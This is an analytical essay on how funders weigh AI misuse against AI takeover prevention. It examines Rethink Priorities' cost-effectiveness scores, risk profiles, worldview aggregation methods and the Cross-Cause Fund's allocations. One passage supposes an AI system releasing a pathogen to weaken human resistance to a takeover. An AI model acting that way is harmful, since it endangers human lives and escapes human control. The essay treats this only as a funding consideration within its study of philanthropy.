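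This process has some of the advantages of diversification, since one person's strong conviction can get a project funded despite the others' doubts. But each recommender has a mix of moral views, forecasts and opinions about particular teams, so the 86% could come from longtermists who fear takeover, from people who expect AI to kill many of those alive today, or from a stronger set of AI applicants. As at Coefficient Giving, some of the AI money pays for work on misuse.

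### Exchange rates that change every year

A funder with fixed budgets makes implicit trade-offs between worldviews even if it refuses to compare them. In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Nuño Sempere infers these trade-offs from the projects a funder supports and rejects. If it funds a project that produces 3 units of one good and rejects an equally expensive project that produces 5 units of another, it must value the 3 units more than the 5. When opportunities change from year to year but the budgets stay the same, the implied values can contradict each other.

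Suppose the donor now has $100 million a year for two years and always gives $80 million to misuse and $20 million to takeover. In the first year, $1 million of misuse work saves 200 present lives and $1 million of takeover work saves 100 million future ones, as in the original example. In the second year, misuse work becomes half as effective and takeover work twice as effective. Leaving aside each grant's smaller benefits to the other group, the results are:

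| Plan | Year 1: misuse / takeover | Year 2: misuse / takeover | Present lives saved | Future lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budgets | $80M / $20M | $80M / $20M | 24,000 | 6 × 10⁹ |
| Trade | $100M / $0 | $60M / $40M | 26,000 | 8 × 10⁹ |

With fixed budgets, the donor misses the chance to save 2,000 present lives and 2 billion future ones. In the first year, $1 million can save either 200 present lives or 100 million future ones, a rate of 500,000 future lives for each present life. In the second year, the rate is 2 million to one. If she had used any single exchange rate between those two figures, she would have moved money toward misuse in the first year and toward takeover in the second.

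Sempere quotes the 2018 plan's separate standards for each bucket as a sign that Open Philanthropy had this problem. But the plan also let each bucket save money for later, which reduces the loss. If the takeover budget kept its $20 million until the second year, it would save 8 billion future lives by itself. The misuse budget would still spend as before and save 24,000 people. To save the other 2,000 people, the misuse budget would have to borrow that $20 million in the first year and repay it in the second.

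Such loans require the funder to guess next year's opportunities, and a wrong guess could leave both views worse off. Open Philanthropy also had reason to keep budgets stable, because specialists and grantees need to plan ahead. This justifies some rigidity, but not a rule against trading when the gain is clear.

Sempere acknowledges that trading between worldviews would solve the problem, but he considers it a patch. The exchange rate would depend on arbitrary facts about each side's bargaining position. He would rather have funders estimate directly how much they value different outcomes and equalize the value of the last dollar spent on each cause in each year. He thinks better estimates would cost a large foundation less than $10 million, but concedes that such estimates are very rudimentary for longtermist work, where they would matter most.

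Coefficient Giving already accepts his reasoning within global health. It is trying to align its funding bar with GiveWell's because, if the bars differed, it could do more good by moving money from one to the other. It does not align bars across worldviews because it thinks they have no common unit. But the trade in the table saves more present lives and more future lives, so a funder can see that it is better without knowing how to weigh one against the other.

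### Is a split better than the highest expected value?

Under worldview diversification, unlike under MEC, the donor gives each worldview control of a share of the budget, so no worldview gets the whole budget just because it implies larger stakes. If she comes to think that a worldview never deserved any credence, she has lost only the share she gave it.

Defenders of diversification often concede that MEC might suit a perfect reasoner, but they worry that people miss considerations and make mistakes in long calculations. If a donor puts everything behind one calculation, a single error can waste all of it. A defender of MEC can reply that the donor should discount numbers she doesn't trust. Ordinary distrust wouldn't change which of the three grants ranks first, because takeover stays on top at 20% credence even if the future is only a tiny fraction of the assumed size. To justify the 80/20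 split on these grounds, she would need to distrust the whole method, as Karnofsky did, and not just its inputs.

Even someone who rejects MEC because two worldviews have no common measure of value needs a further argument for giving a view with 80% credence 80% of the budget. Open Philanthropy called an even split between two worldviews "blunt and unprincipled," and was drawn to fairness because it imagined worldviews as separate agents. Adjusting the shares for the stakes might seem more reasonable, but a large enough adjustment brings swamping back. The donor has to decide how much swamping to tolerate, and she won't find the answer in the 2018 plan or the current statement.

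It is also unclear whether a funder should diversify its own budget or try to make the world's total spending more diverse. Coefficient Giving gives away over $1 billion a year, about 0.001% of the world's economic output. Nearly all the rest of the world's spending serves people alive today. Open Philanthropy suggested in 2018 that if 99% of philanthropy followed one of two equally appealing worldviews, a funder might favor the other. By that reasoning, a donor with 80% credence in the present-generation view could still give her whole $100 million to preventing AI takeover, because this would move the world's spending closer to the split she believes in.

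## Rethink Priorities' models: how a fund gets its score

Rethink Priorities, which made the moral parliament tool, has tried to estimate how much good real funds do. The figures in the three-grant example were only assumed, and Coefficient Giving does not compare its worldviews on a single scale. Rethink Priorities' models take one worldview at a time and score malaria nets, biosecurity and AI safety in the same unit, so a donor with that worldview can see where another dollar does the most good. The organization uses these scores in its Cross-Cause Fund, which combines several worldviews to divide donors' money.

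### The 2023 model

Rethink Priorities' first cross-cause model, released in 2023, estimated how many years of healthy life, or the equivalent, $1,000 would save if spent on global health, animal welfare or preventing existential catastrophes. Users entered a range of possible values for each uncertain quantity. The software drew one value from each range, calculated a result, and repeated this 150,000 times.

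In the model, a project could change existential risk for a few decades but not permanently. In most runs the project made no difference. In a few it saved humanity, which went on to settle the galaxy, and in a few others it caused human extinction.

By default, the model covered only 1,000 years, with everyone still on Earth. If a user extended the period, people eventually spread from the solar system in every direction at a constant speed. The value of preventing extinction then depended mainly on how fast they spread and how long they lasted. Settled space is a growing sphere, so doubling the speed multiplies its volume at any given date by eight. Doubling the time until extinction multiplies the total years lived by about sixteen, because the sphere gets bigger and people live in it for longer. Doubling the value of each life only doubles the result. Nobody can rule out fast expansion,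 and even a small chance of it gave work on existential risk an enormous average value.

That average was also unstable when the future was long. 150,000 runs were too few to show whether a project did good or harm, because the average kept changing sign from one batch to the next. The sign became stable only after billions of runs. One reason was that Rethink Priorities gave AI projects a real chance of raising the risk they were supposed to lower. It also warned that the projects' average value could be hugely negative if they tended to backfire in the same futures where humanity would have spread quickly. The model left out connections of this kind.

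### From life-years to a score

Rethink Priorities (2026) announced the Cross-Cause Fund in May, along with a new model that scores whole grantmaking funds instead of single projects. Researchers estimate what each fund would achieve in six periods, from the next five years to everything more than 500 years away. Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* gives these effects per $1 million. Global health funds get credit for years of life saved, disability averted and income gained. Funds that work to prevent global catastrophes get credit for the years of life this saves on average.

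The worldview supplies a moral weight for each kind of effect, a discount factor between 0 and 1 for each period, and an attitude to risk. For a single effect,

score = moral weight × (value₁ × discount₁ + … + value₆ × discount₆)

where value₁ is the effect in the first period and discount₁ is that period's factor. A fund's total is the sum over all its effects.

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* goes through an example with the dataset of 31 March 2026. (Donor Compass is the public version of the model.) The worldview is that of a longtermist who cares only about humans and takes averages at face value. A year of life has a weight of 1, a year of disability averted 0.8, and doubling one person's income for a year 0.3. For GiveWell's fund, saving lives contributes the following:

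| Years from now | Years of life saved | Discount factor | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 11,706 | 1.00 | 11,706 |
| 5–10 | 910 | 0.95 | 864.5 |
| 10–20 | 325 | 0.85 | 276.25 |
| 20–100 | 65 | 0.70 | 45.5 |
| 100–500 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Over 500 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

These add up to 12,892. Rethink Priorities gives 12,895, presumably because it rounded the inputs. It also labels the effect "lives saved", but the figures must be years of life, because at about $4,000 per life, $1 million saves 250 people, and 13,006 years is 52 years each. Counting less disability and higher incomes as well brings GiveWell's total to 20,024.

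The funds that work on global catastrophes score vastly higher. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity fund, gets 1.12 × 10³¹. At the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, the nuclear weapons fund gets 1.11 × 10³¹ and the AI safety fund gets 1.10 × 10³⁰. Almost all of this comes from the last period, in which Sentinel Bio saves around 10³² years of life per $1 million on average. A grant cannot lower the chance of extinction by more than 100%, so the future in this model must contain at least that many years of life. That is more than 10³⁰ lives of 80 years each, over a million times Greaves and MacAskill's main figure of 10²⁴.

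With numbers this large, the discount for distant years has almost no effect on the ranking. The factor for the last period is 0.10, and GiveWell would overtake Sentinel Bio only if that factor were below about 2 × 10⁻²⁸. Laura Duffy, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, confirmed in the discussion of the launch that any weight meaningfully above zero gives catastrophic-risk funds a very large score.

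This longtermist would give all of her first $10 million to Sentinel Bio. The model lowers a fund's score for the next dollar as the fund receives more money, so she would split $100 million between Sentinel Bio ($60 million) and the nuclear fund ($40 million). The AI fund would get nothing because, by these scores, biosecurity work does about ten times as much good per dollar.

### Possible reasons for the gap

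It is surprising that a longtermist would rank AI so low, because many longtermists think AI is the most likely cause of extinction. One possible reason is that the example leaves one setting at zero. In the May version of the model, this setting could lower a worldview's score for every fund outside AI by the chance that an AI catastrophe would make the fund's work pointless. For the Cross-Cause Fund, Marcus Davis chose 40% after informally asking several people in the field. But at 40%, Sentinel Bio would still score six times as high as the AI fund. The reduction would have to exceed 90% for AI to come first.

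The researchers may also think that AI causes less of the total extinction risk, or that money does less to lower it. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes the division of extinction risk among AI, biology and nuclear weapons as uncertain, and says that small changes in it can move a lot of money. The home page of Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* expresses less confidence in how the fund divides money among these three dangers than in the rest of its allocation. Low expectations of what AI grants could achieve do not explain the gap, because in the scores for a more skeptical donor, the AI fund has a larger upside than Sentinel Bio, as well as a much larger downside.

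### Discounting the best outcomes

A risk profile is the rule that turns a fund's range of possible outcomes into one number. The neutral profile takes the average. The "downside critical" profile multiplies every harm by five before averaging. The weighted linear utility profile gives larger benefits less weight and larger harms more weight, up to double.

The "upside skeptical" profile distrusts the most optimistic results. It ranks a fund's possible outcomes from worst to best and counts everything up to the 97.5th percentile in full. Between the 97.5th and 99.9th percentiles, an outcome at percentile p has a weight of

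e^(−(ln 100 ÷ 1.5) × (p − 97.5))

The weight is about 22% at the 98th percentile, about 1% at the 99th, and zero above the 99.9th. The model then divides by the average weight, which is about 0.98.

| Fund | Neutral | Upside skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| AI fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
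| Lead Exposure Action Fund | 18,689 | 16,994 |

All three catastrophic-risk funds now have negative scores, and a $10 million budget goes to GiveWell. GiveWell loses only about 1% of its score, because its best results are not far from its typical ones. But Duffy has conceded that the model may overstate what another dollar to GiveWell achieves, because the researchers used the average value of its 2025 grants. If the true figure were more than about 14% lower, a skeptical donor would instead choose the other health fund, for work on lead poisoning.

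The signs change because the profile removes the best outcomes and keeps the worst. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of saving the whole future, a 0.1% chance of ruining it, and otherwise does nothing. On average it is worth 0.9% of the future's value. The good outcomes all lie above the 99th percentile, so the profile counts only about 0.3% of their contribution but counts the bad outcomes in full. The score falls to about −0.1% of the future's value.

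Rethink Priorities says the scores are negative because the model now treats the most likely outcome as slightly harmful. That explanation is misleading for the AI fund. The fund's score is still an average, and it is more than twice as large in magnitude as Sentinel Bio's neutral score, so its size must come from very large and probably rare disasters.

### A small difference between two large numbers

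The difference between the two columns roughly measures how much the best outcomes add to each fund's score. It is about 2.8 × 10³¹ for the AI fund and 1.2 × 10³¹ for Sentinel Bio. All other outcomes add up to a loss of about 2.7 × 10³¹ for the AI fund but only 5 × 10²⁹ for Sentinel Bio. The AI fund scores so much lower because the assumed harm from its grants cancels about 96% of the gain from its best outcomes. If its losses were as small as Sentinel Bio's, its score would be more than double Sentinel Bio's.

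The ten-to-one ratio is therefore fragile. If the AI fund's upside were about 4% smaller, its neutral score would fall below zero. If its losses were about 40% smaller, its score would match biosecurity's. Nobody can estimate either quantity that precisely, and the averages in the 2023 model changed sign partly because AI projects could backfire. Rethink Priorities promises a detailed sensitivity analysis in its *Frequently asked questions*, which might show how much the ranking depends on this assumption.

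Readers cannot tell from the scores what kind of harm the researchers expect. AI safety grants might speed up the development of dangerous systems, or make AI more useful to malicious people, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung fear. Commenting on Rethink Priorities' announcement, Nick Laing noted that people still hotly debate whether work on AI risk has done more good than harm.

The takeover grant in the three-grant example has no harmful side effects. If side effects canceled 96% of its benefit to future people, its lead over the misuse grant on the longtermist view would shrink from 50:1 to 2:1. A donor who accepts the example's other numbers could still put takeover first, but she would need to be fairly sure that the side effects would not be even slightly worse than this.

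The funds' scores, like Coefficient Giving's budgets, can't be used to rank misuse against takeover, because a biosecurity fund is only a rough stand-in for misuse work and an AI fund for takeover work. Davis points out that AI could cause some catastrophes through biology. If an AI system released a pathogen to weaken human resistance to a takeover, a stockpile of protective equipment would help prevent the takeover.

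### Fanaticism about harm

The donor has good reason to distrust the best outcomes, because much of the average value in the 2023 model came from rare runs that combined extreme values for several quantities, most of them guesses. If the guesses for the speed of expansion and the time until extinction are both three times too high, a project will look about 2,000 times better than it is. Under the upside-skeptical profile, a fund no longer gets all the money because of such guesses. The donor can adopt this profile and still believe that future people count.

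But the gradual part of the curve does little to stop huge stakes from dominating. The following table applies it to a project that either achieves one large success or does nothing.

| Chance of success | Share of the average benefit that still counts |
|---|---|
| 10% | 80% |
| 5% | 58% |
| 2.5% | 13% |
| 1% | 0.3% |
| 0.2% | 0.04% |
| 0.1% or less | 0 |

If a project with a 0.2% chance of success had an average benefit of 10³¹, the profile would reduce that benefit to about 4 × 10²⁷, which is far more than GiveWell's score. At a 0.1% chance, it would reduce the benefit to zero. The profile therefore prevents fanaticism about benefits only where the weight is exactly zero, which makes it a version of rounding small probabilities down to zero.

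Rethink Priorities acknowledges that the 97.5th percentile is a judgment call and that another threshold would give different results. Under the current rule, a project with a 3% chance of success keeps 28% of its average benefit. It would keep about 78% if the same curve began at the 99th percentile, and almost nothing if it began at the 95th. The smooth curve avoids a sudden jump at the threshold, but it gives a donor no reason to choose one threshold over another.

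In the three-grant example, the result depends on whether the percentiles rank possible outcomes or estimates of a grant's average effect. If they rank outcomes, the misuse and takeover grants both score zero, because the misuse grant has a 1-in-50,000 chance of preventing its disaster and the takeover grant a 1-in-a-million chance. The donor would then reject the misuse grant even if she cared only about the present generation and knew that the grant saved 20,000 people on average. If they rank estimates, nothing changes, because the donor is certain of the facts and has only one estimate for each grant.

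The current method separates these two concerns. Each worldview has a "skeptical profile", which sets how much to distrust extreme estimates, and a risk profile, which sets how much to penalize grants that might do nothing or cause harm. This is an improvement because a donor can distrust extreme estimates without being averse to risk, and vice versa.

Keeping harms at full weight is harder to defend. A donor who doubts that the future will contain 10³⁰ lives should doubt it equally whether a grant might save that future or destroy it. The skeptical scores instead replace fanaticism about benefits with fanaticism about harm. They imply that talking someone out of giving $1 to the AI fund would do more good than giving GiveWell a trillion dollars, though the model never recommends this because it only allocates money.

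In the discussion of the launch, Michael St Jules suggested a more even-handed rule that would discount extreme benefits and extreme harms alike, though he was thinking of effects on wild animals. This would remove the strangest result for the AI fund if the harm lies mostly in its very worst outcomes. The donor would still have to decide how much of each tail to ignore.

Risk aversion can count for or against work on catastrophes. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty*, which introduced the 2023 research, distinguishes several kinds. A donor who especially wants to avoid the worst states of the world has an extra reason to prevent extinction, while one who especially wants her own money not to be wasted or do harm has a reason to prefer malaria nets. The upside-skeptical profile is based only on the difference a grant makes, so it is closer to the second attitude. A cautious donor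 who is frightened of AI may have the first attitude, in which case the profile gives the wrong answer for her.

### The assumption that the danger will pass

Both columns of scores depend on an assumption about how risky later centuries will be. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of going extinct every century. If it survives this century, it can expect to last about ten more. It has a 90% chance of surviving this one, so the average number of further centuries is nine. With 7 billion births per century, that is 63 billion future lives. But if the risk is 10% this century and one in a million per century afterwards, the average is about 900,000 centuries and 6.3 × 10¹⁵ lives. Preventing extinction this century is then 100,000 times as valuable, even though the risk this century is the same.

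The idea that humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk falls to a low level, is known as the time of perils hypothesis. The 10¹⁶ lives in the three-grant example require something like it. Without it, a donor who maximized expected choiceworthiness with 20% credence in longtermism would choose differently:

| Constant chance of extinction per century | First choice at 20% credence in longtermism |
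|---|---|
| Below about 5% | Takeover grant |
| About 5% to 12% | Shared safeguard |
| Above about 12% | Misuse grant |

The safeguard would rank first if Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over the next century also applied to every later century. High estimates of the risk therefore strengthen the longtermist case for preventing takeover only if the risk ends.

Duffy says the 2026 model largely assumes the time of perils hypothesis because it makes the far future manageable to model and because many people who work on catastrophic risks believe it. She also calls this assumption a weakness, since the risk might stay flat or rise and fall many times. Her reasons for using it are sensible for a first version, but they aren't evidence that the hypothesis is true, and a model built on the field's own assumptions will tend to make the field look important.

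The research behind Rethink Priorities' 2023 overview had already raised serious doubts about the hypothesis. It found that the argument from a time of perils needs so many uncertain premises that relying on it "may amount to fanaticism". Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* studied how the value of reducing risk depends on the path that risk takes, how long a reduction lasts and how the value of civilization grows. According to the overview, the value was astronomical under only a few of the assumptions. When the researchers counted only the next few generations, work on existential risk was probably no more than ten times as cost-effective as global health work. In the 2026 scores, Sentinel Bio's score is more than 10²⁶ times GiveWell's.

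But doubting the hypothesis is not enough to change a risk-neutral donor's choice. Even if she sees only a 1% chance that the danger falls to one in a million per century, the expected number of future lives is still more than 6 × 10¹³, and the takeover grant still ranks first at 20% credence in longtermism. To choose differently, she would have to be almost certain that the danger will never pass, or refuse to base her choice on such a small chance.

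The usual explanation of why the danger would pass is that AI that reliably shares human goals would help people deal with every other threat. This affects the comparison between misuse and takeover, because preventing a pandemic would then have its full long-term value only if somebody also solves the problem of AI takeover. The example for the risk-neutral longtermist doesn't lower the value of preventing a pandemic to account for this, because it sets the reduction for an AI catastrophe at zero.

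Rethink Priorities has since added two factors for each period. One reduces effects that might fade or that depend on too large a future, and the other leaves out effects whose direction nobody can judge. Both apply to benefits and harms. They help a donor state her doubts, but a factor of 0.01 for the last period would still leave scores of around 10²⁹. To keep the far future from dominating the result, she would have to set a factor to zero or close to it.

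The revised model also separates years of life saved from years lived by people born later, so a donor with the present-generation view can give no weight to the people born later. In the May version she could only discount by date, which didn't distinguish the two groups, because a year of life 30 years from now might belong to someone alive today or to someone not yet born.

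## The Cross-Cause Fund: several worldviews and several methods combined

The Cross-Cause Fund serves donors who are not sure of any one worldview and so cannot act on a single worldview's scores. It pools their gifts and passes the money on to eight specialized funds that work on global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. Rethink Priorities launched it in May 2026 with a model that includes several worldviews. The model also uses several methods to combine them, because philosophers disagree about how to do so.

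### From 14 worldviews to one split

At launch the fund used 14 worldviews, each with its own credence. They disagree about how much animals matter, whether to count effects in the far future, and how to treat long shots. A commenter who had looked through the inputs put the total credence in consequentialism, the family of views on which only results matter, at 60%. Views based on duties or prohibitions do not naturally produce scores, so Rethink Priorities uses what it calls proxies, which are meant to reach the same recommendations as those views without copying their reasoning.

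Each method divides the same imaginary budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million. After every step, the model lowers the score of any fund that has just received money, because the best opportunities are funded first. Rethink Priorities used nine methods at launch and six by November, including Nash bargaining and maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC). It also gives each method a credence, and the final split is the average of the methods' splits, weighted by those credences. For example, if methods with 60% of the credence gave biosecurity $20 million and the other methods gave it $70 million, biosecurity would get 0.6 × $20 million + 0.4 × $70 million = $40 million, or 20% of the total.

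Rethink Priorities commissioned a report on these methods from Harry Lloyd, one of the philosophers behind Moral Marketplace Theory. Lloyd recommends putting no more than 50% credence in any single method. In its FAQ, Rethink Priorities says it prioritizes bargaining methods so that one extreme view cannot take the whole budget.

The procedure can spread a method's share of the money too widely. Each method is used to plan the full $200 million, even if its credence is only 10%, and a plan for a large budget spreads money more widely than a plan for a small one. The risk-neutral longtermist from Rethink Priorities' example would give a first $10 million entirely to the biosecurity fund, Sentinel Bio, but would split $100 million 60/40 between Sentinel Bio and the nuclear fund. If a method with a weight of 10% produced that 60/40 plan, its share would be $6 million for Sentinel Bio and $4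 million for the nuclear fund. All $10 million should have gone to Sentinel Bio according to the longtermist's own scores, unless money from the other methods had already filled its best opportunities.

### Two methods applied to the same scores

Rethink Priorities tested two of the methods on a budget of $10 million. The imagined donor has 80% credence in a worldview that is skeptical of the most optimistic estimates and 20% in a risk-neutral one. This split is different from the 80/20 split in the three-grant example. Both worldviews here give the same weight to future people and differ only on whether to trust extreme results.

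With a credence-weighted split, GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio gets $2 million. Under MEC, Sentinel Bio gets everything. The totals behind the second result follow from the scores that Rethink Priorities published for each worldview:

| Fund | Neutral score × 0.2 | Skeptical score × 0.8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 2.24 × 10³⁰ | −4.1 × 10²⁹ | 1.83 × 10³⁰ |
| Nuclear fund | 2.22 × 10³⁰ | −4.2 × 10²⁹ | 1.80 × 10³⁰ |
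| AI fund | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | −2.17 × 10³¹ | −2.15 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 4,005 | 15,837 | 19,842 |

Rethink Priorities explains that the neutral scores, at around 10³¹, overwhelm skeptical scores of around 10⁴. That is true of GiveWell's skeptical score, but the catastrophic-risk funds have enormous negative scores under the skeptical worldview. The donor is therefore weighing a possible benefit to the far future against a possible harm to it. Sentinel Bio comes first as long as the donor's credence in the neutral worldview is above about 4.4%. Below that, GiveWell gets everything. If the skeptical worldview had given the catastrophic-risk funds a score of zero instead, GiveWell would have come first only at a credence below about 2 in 10²⁷.

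The AI fund does far worse. Its total is positive only if the donor has more than 96% credence in the neutral worldview, and even then Sentinel Bio scores at least about ten times as high. The AI fund gets no money in any of the published tests.

Another test uses $100 million, with 30% credence in the skeptical worldview and 70% in the neutral one. In a credence-weighted split, the skeptical worldview gets $30 million, which all goes to GiveWell. The neutral worldview gets $70 million, with $40 million going to Sentinel Bio and $30 million to the nuclear fund. This money is spread over two funds because each grant makes the next one less useful.

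Under MEC, even with diminishing returns, GiveWell would in practice receive nothing until the biosecurity and nuclear funds could use no more money. Another dollar to Sentinel Bio would have to become more than 10²⁶ times less effective before GiveWell looked better.

The last test adds animal welfare. It gives 45% of the credence to longtermists, 40% to animal welfare advocates, and 15% to skeptics who favor GiveWell. Of $100 million, catastrophic risks get $45 million, with $27 million going to Sentinel Bio and $18 million to the nuclear fund. Animal welfare gets $40 million and GiveWell $15 million. Each cause's share equals the credence in its worldview. Estimates of cost-effectiveness affect only the choice of funds within each cause, so if animal charities became ten times as effective, no money would move between causes. The actual fund responds more to such changes because it also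 uses methods that compare how strongly the worldviews favor each option.

### The recommended split and the first grants

At launch, Rethink Priorities published a split that gave 46% to animal welfare ($92 million of the assumed $200 million) and 54% to global health and catastrophic risks combined. The fund revises its percentages as the model changes.

In its first round of grants, Rethink Priorities distributed more than $700,000 according to the recommended split. This is less than half of one $2 million step in the model. The fund still uses the split for $200 million because it treats each gift as part of a combined "megadonor", whose total giving determines the right division. This makes sense if donations eventually total close to $200 million. If they don't, some early gifts will have gone to second choices while the first choices still had plenty of room for more funding. Diminishing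 returns are therefore not a reason to spread such a small sum, though disagreement between worldviews still is.

At the full $200 million, the recommended amount for some recipients could be several times their current budget, so Rethink Priorities holds back part of the money until it sees which opportunities come up.

Rethink Priorities has less confidence in the division among the AI, biosecurity and nuclear funds, which depends on how much of the total extinction risk comes from each danger. On the neutral worldview, the published scores are 1.12 for Sentinel Bio and 1.11 for the nuclear fund, a gap of about 1%. Nobody can estimate the share of the risk that comes from nuclear weapons, or how much grants could reduce it, to within 1%. If the researchers had made either estimate slightly higher, the longtermist's first $10 million would have gone to the nuclear fund.

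Using many worldviews does not help with this problem. By November, every worldview in the model used the same estimates of what each fund achieves. Worldviews can give less weight to those estimates or leave out the later years, but they cannot differ on whether AI or pathogens account for most of the extinction risk. An error in the shared estimates therefore affects every worldview and all six methods. This is a serious gap for a donor choosing between misuse and takeover, since much of the disagreement between experts is about how the risk is divided. The fund could fill it by adding worldviews that divide the risk differently, since its worldviews can include factual beliefs.

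The sensitivity analysis would show how much the split changes when an estimate does. Duffy said in May that the team would release it soon, but in November it was still in preparation.

### Why animals get so much and the far future does not get more

Rethink Priorities gives three reasons for the large share for animals. Most of the beings that can plausibly suffer are animals, some charities help very large numbers of them at low cost, and the results are easier to observe than a reduction in extinction risk. The last reason matters most in the comparison with AI, because a campaign against cages loses little value under a risk-averse worldview. Animal charities look riskier under such worldviews in a later version of the model, which separates the chance that an animal's welfare matters at all from how much it matters if it does. Helping a chicken that may feel nothing therefore now counts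 as risky.

Some of the inputs are rough. To estimate how many hens a dollar helps through The Humane League, a charity that campaigns against cages, Duffy combined two figures. An outside evaluator's best guess was 11 hens per dollar. The charity's own figure for 2015 to 2024 was 2 per dollar, which she multiplied by 6 to 15 to allow for how much sooner the campaigns freed hens. She then cut the result by 70%, because the next dollar probably achieves less than past ones did. The combined estimate was 10 hens per dollar.

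Vasco Grilo, a frequent commenter on the fund, asked Duffy how she had arrived at the published range. While answering, she found that its upper end should have been 29, not 22, and corrected it. Grilo also pointed out that the outside evaluator's figure describes past spending too, so it should get some discount. If it got the same 70% discount, the combined estimate would fall by about half. Duffy thought other factors mattered more to the fund's split. She is probably right about the choice between animals and people, because worldviews can disagree about the value of a hen's welfare by far more than a factor of two.

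Putting any real weight on effects more than 500 years away gives the catastrophic-risk funds enormous scores. In the discussion of Rethink Priorities' launch announcement, Duffy said that using many worldviews limited this problem. Five of the 14 worldviews, with 30% of the credence, ignored effects more than 100 years away.

The other 70% of the credence was in worldviews that give at least some weight to later centuries, yet catastrophic risks could get at most 54% of the money, and less after global health received its share. So giving weight to the far future does not reliably lead to funding work on catastrophic risks. Duffy explains that a very risk-averse person who gives the period after 500 years a weight of just 1% might avoid some of these funds. A grant that backfired could do permanent harm, so a longer future makes these funds look worse to such a person.

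### The dispute over the AI discount

A commenter named Chris doubted that 46% should go to ordinary animal welfare projects when AI might soon change the world enough to make those projects irrelevant. Davis replied that the model already cut the scores of all funds outside AI by 40%, which he thought was enough to cover both the chance of extinction and the chance that AI would make other work less useful. He added that the animal funds could change their plans, and that AI might help them by making it much cheaper to monitor conditions on farms. Chris answered that competent organizations adapt better than others, but that many would still be slow to change.

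Davis had settled on the 40% after informal conversations. He conceded that it was only an approximation and hoped to improve it with a survey or a structured expert panel. But when he tried a discount of 90%, AI got only a little more money.

This is surprising at first, because the higher discount makes every other fund look six times worse relative to AI (their scores are multiplied by 0.1 instead of 0.6). Davis attributed the result to interactions among attitudes to risk, diminishing returns, cost-effectiveness and the aggregation methods. The published scores show part of how this works. For a risk-neutral longtermist, a 90% discount brings Sentinel Bio's score almost level with the AI fund's, so the AI fund could expect a share of a large budget. On a skeptical worldview, the AI fund's score is negative, meaning its grants do harm, so GiveWell's positive score stays higher however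 much it is discounted. On a worldview that scores animal charities more than six times as high as AI work after the 40% discount, they still score higher after the 90% discount.

Davis also found that the total for catastrophic risks fell when he raised the discount, and suggested that this was because the discount also applies to biosecurity and nuclear work. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the discount applies equally to malaria nets and hen campaigns. Within any one worldview, it therefore leaves the ranking of the non-AI funds unchanged and can only make AI look better. The fall probably comes from the way some of the methods combine the worldviews.

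Rethink Priorities has since replaced the single discount with a separate multiplier for each fund, and it models the chance of extinction separately. A multiplier can be above 1 if AI is likely to make a fund more effective, for instance by speeding up research. This suits biosecurity better than the single discount did, because the same developments that make other grants pointless can make a biosecurity grant more valuable. Davis had already said that he could imagine a different discount for biosecurity, since some of that work also protects against AI.

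### Possible bias

Nick Laing called the project important and impressive but worried about the makeup of the research team. He had asked the chatbot Claude to rank the researchers' interests. By his count, half the team had been strong advocates for animal welfare and nobody had a special interest in global health. He also noted that Davis used to help manage the EA Animal Welfare Fund, which receives 13% of the Cross-Cause Fund's money.

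Davis answered that no organization in effective altruism, including his own, is unbiased on this question, and that this is why his publishes its assumptions. He said that the people Laing had listed were not the main contributors, and that the project's leader, Carmen van Schoubroeck, had started out in global health. Some people who work on catastrophic risks had complained that the organization was too friendly to animals, while some in animal welfare and some in global health thought it favored the other two causes. He asked critics to point to specific inputs they thought were wrong.

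Laing replied that the model might contain hundreds of subjective decisions, and that able economists such as Joseph Stiglitz and Milton Friedman often reached nearly opposite conclusions from careful work. He had reason to examine the Worldview Investigations Team, because Rethink Priorities says that the project team comes mostly from that group and one other of its research groups. But a count of past projects is weak evidence about a person's judgment, and Davis pointed out that the team had worked on animals partly because research in that field had larger gaps.

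The Cross-Cause Fund sends money to funds at four organizations that have made grants to Rethink Priorities: Coefficient Giving (home of the Lead Exposure Action Fund), the Navigation Fund, Longview Philanthropy and the EA Animal Welfare Fund. Rethink Priorities discloses the grants and says it has no part in these organizations' grant decisions. Publishing the inputs lets outsiders catch errors, as Grilo did with the hens, but it is less useful against many small judgments that all lean the same way, since each may look reasonable alone. Davis argued that the effect of many inputs is hard to predict, which makes it hard to push the result in a chosen direction, even unconsciously. He named moral weights for animals and the cost-effectiveness of each cause as exceptions, and Laing was mostly worried about those inputs.

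Davis also said he chose the aggregation methods himself. In his 2025 essay on uncertainty, he argued that allocation methods may matter more than moral theories. If so, much of the fund's result depends on that choice, which has little to do with anyone's background in animal welfare.

### Averaging the methods

Suppose the donor in the three-grant example treats her doubt about methods as the fund does. She still has 80% credence in the present-generation view and 20% in the longtermist view. She puts 50% credence in Nash bargaining, 25% in a plain credence-weighted split and 25% in MEC. These figures are invented, but they follow the fund's advice to put no more than half on any one method.

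| Method | Credence | Misuse | Safeguard | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash bargaining (each view's share as fallback) | 50% | $62 million | $38 million | $0 |
| Credence-weighted split | 25% | $80 million | $0 | $20 million |
| MEC | 25% | $0 | $0 | $100 million |
| **Weighted average** | | **$51 million** | **$19 million** | **$30 million** |

All three grants get money, which would not happen under any single method. Most of the takeover money comes from MEC. If the donor's credence in longtermism fell from 20% to 1%, or even to 3 in a million, takeover would still get about $25 million, because its grant would still receive all of MEC's share. Swamping therefore still occurs, but only within the quarter of the budget allocated by MEC. For anyone who dislikes swamping, this is much better than using MEC alone. Still, the amount for takeover now depends much more on the donor's credence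 in a method than on how much she thinks future people count. Moving ten points of credence from bargaining to MEC would add $10 million to the takeover grant, while raising her credence in longtermism from 1% to 20% would add less than $5 million.
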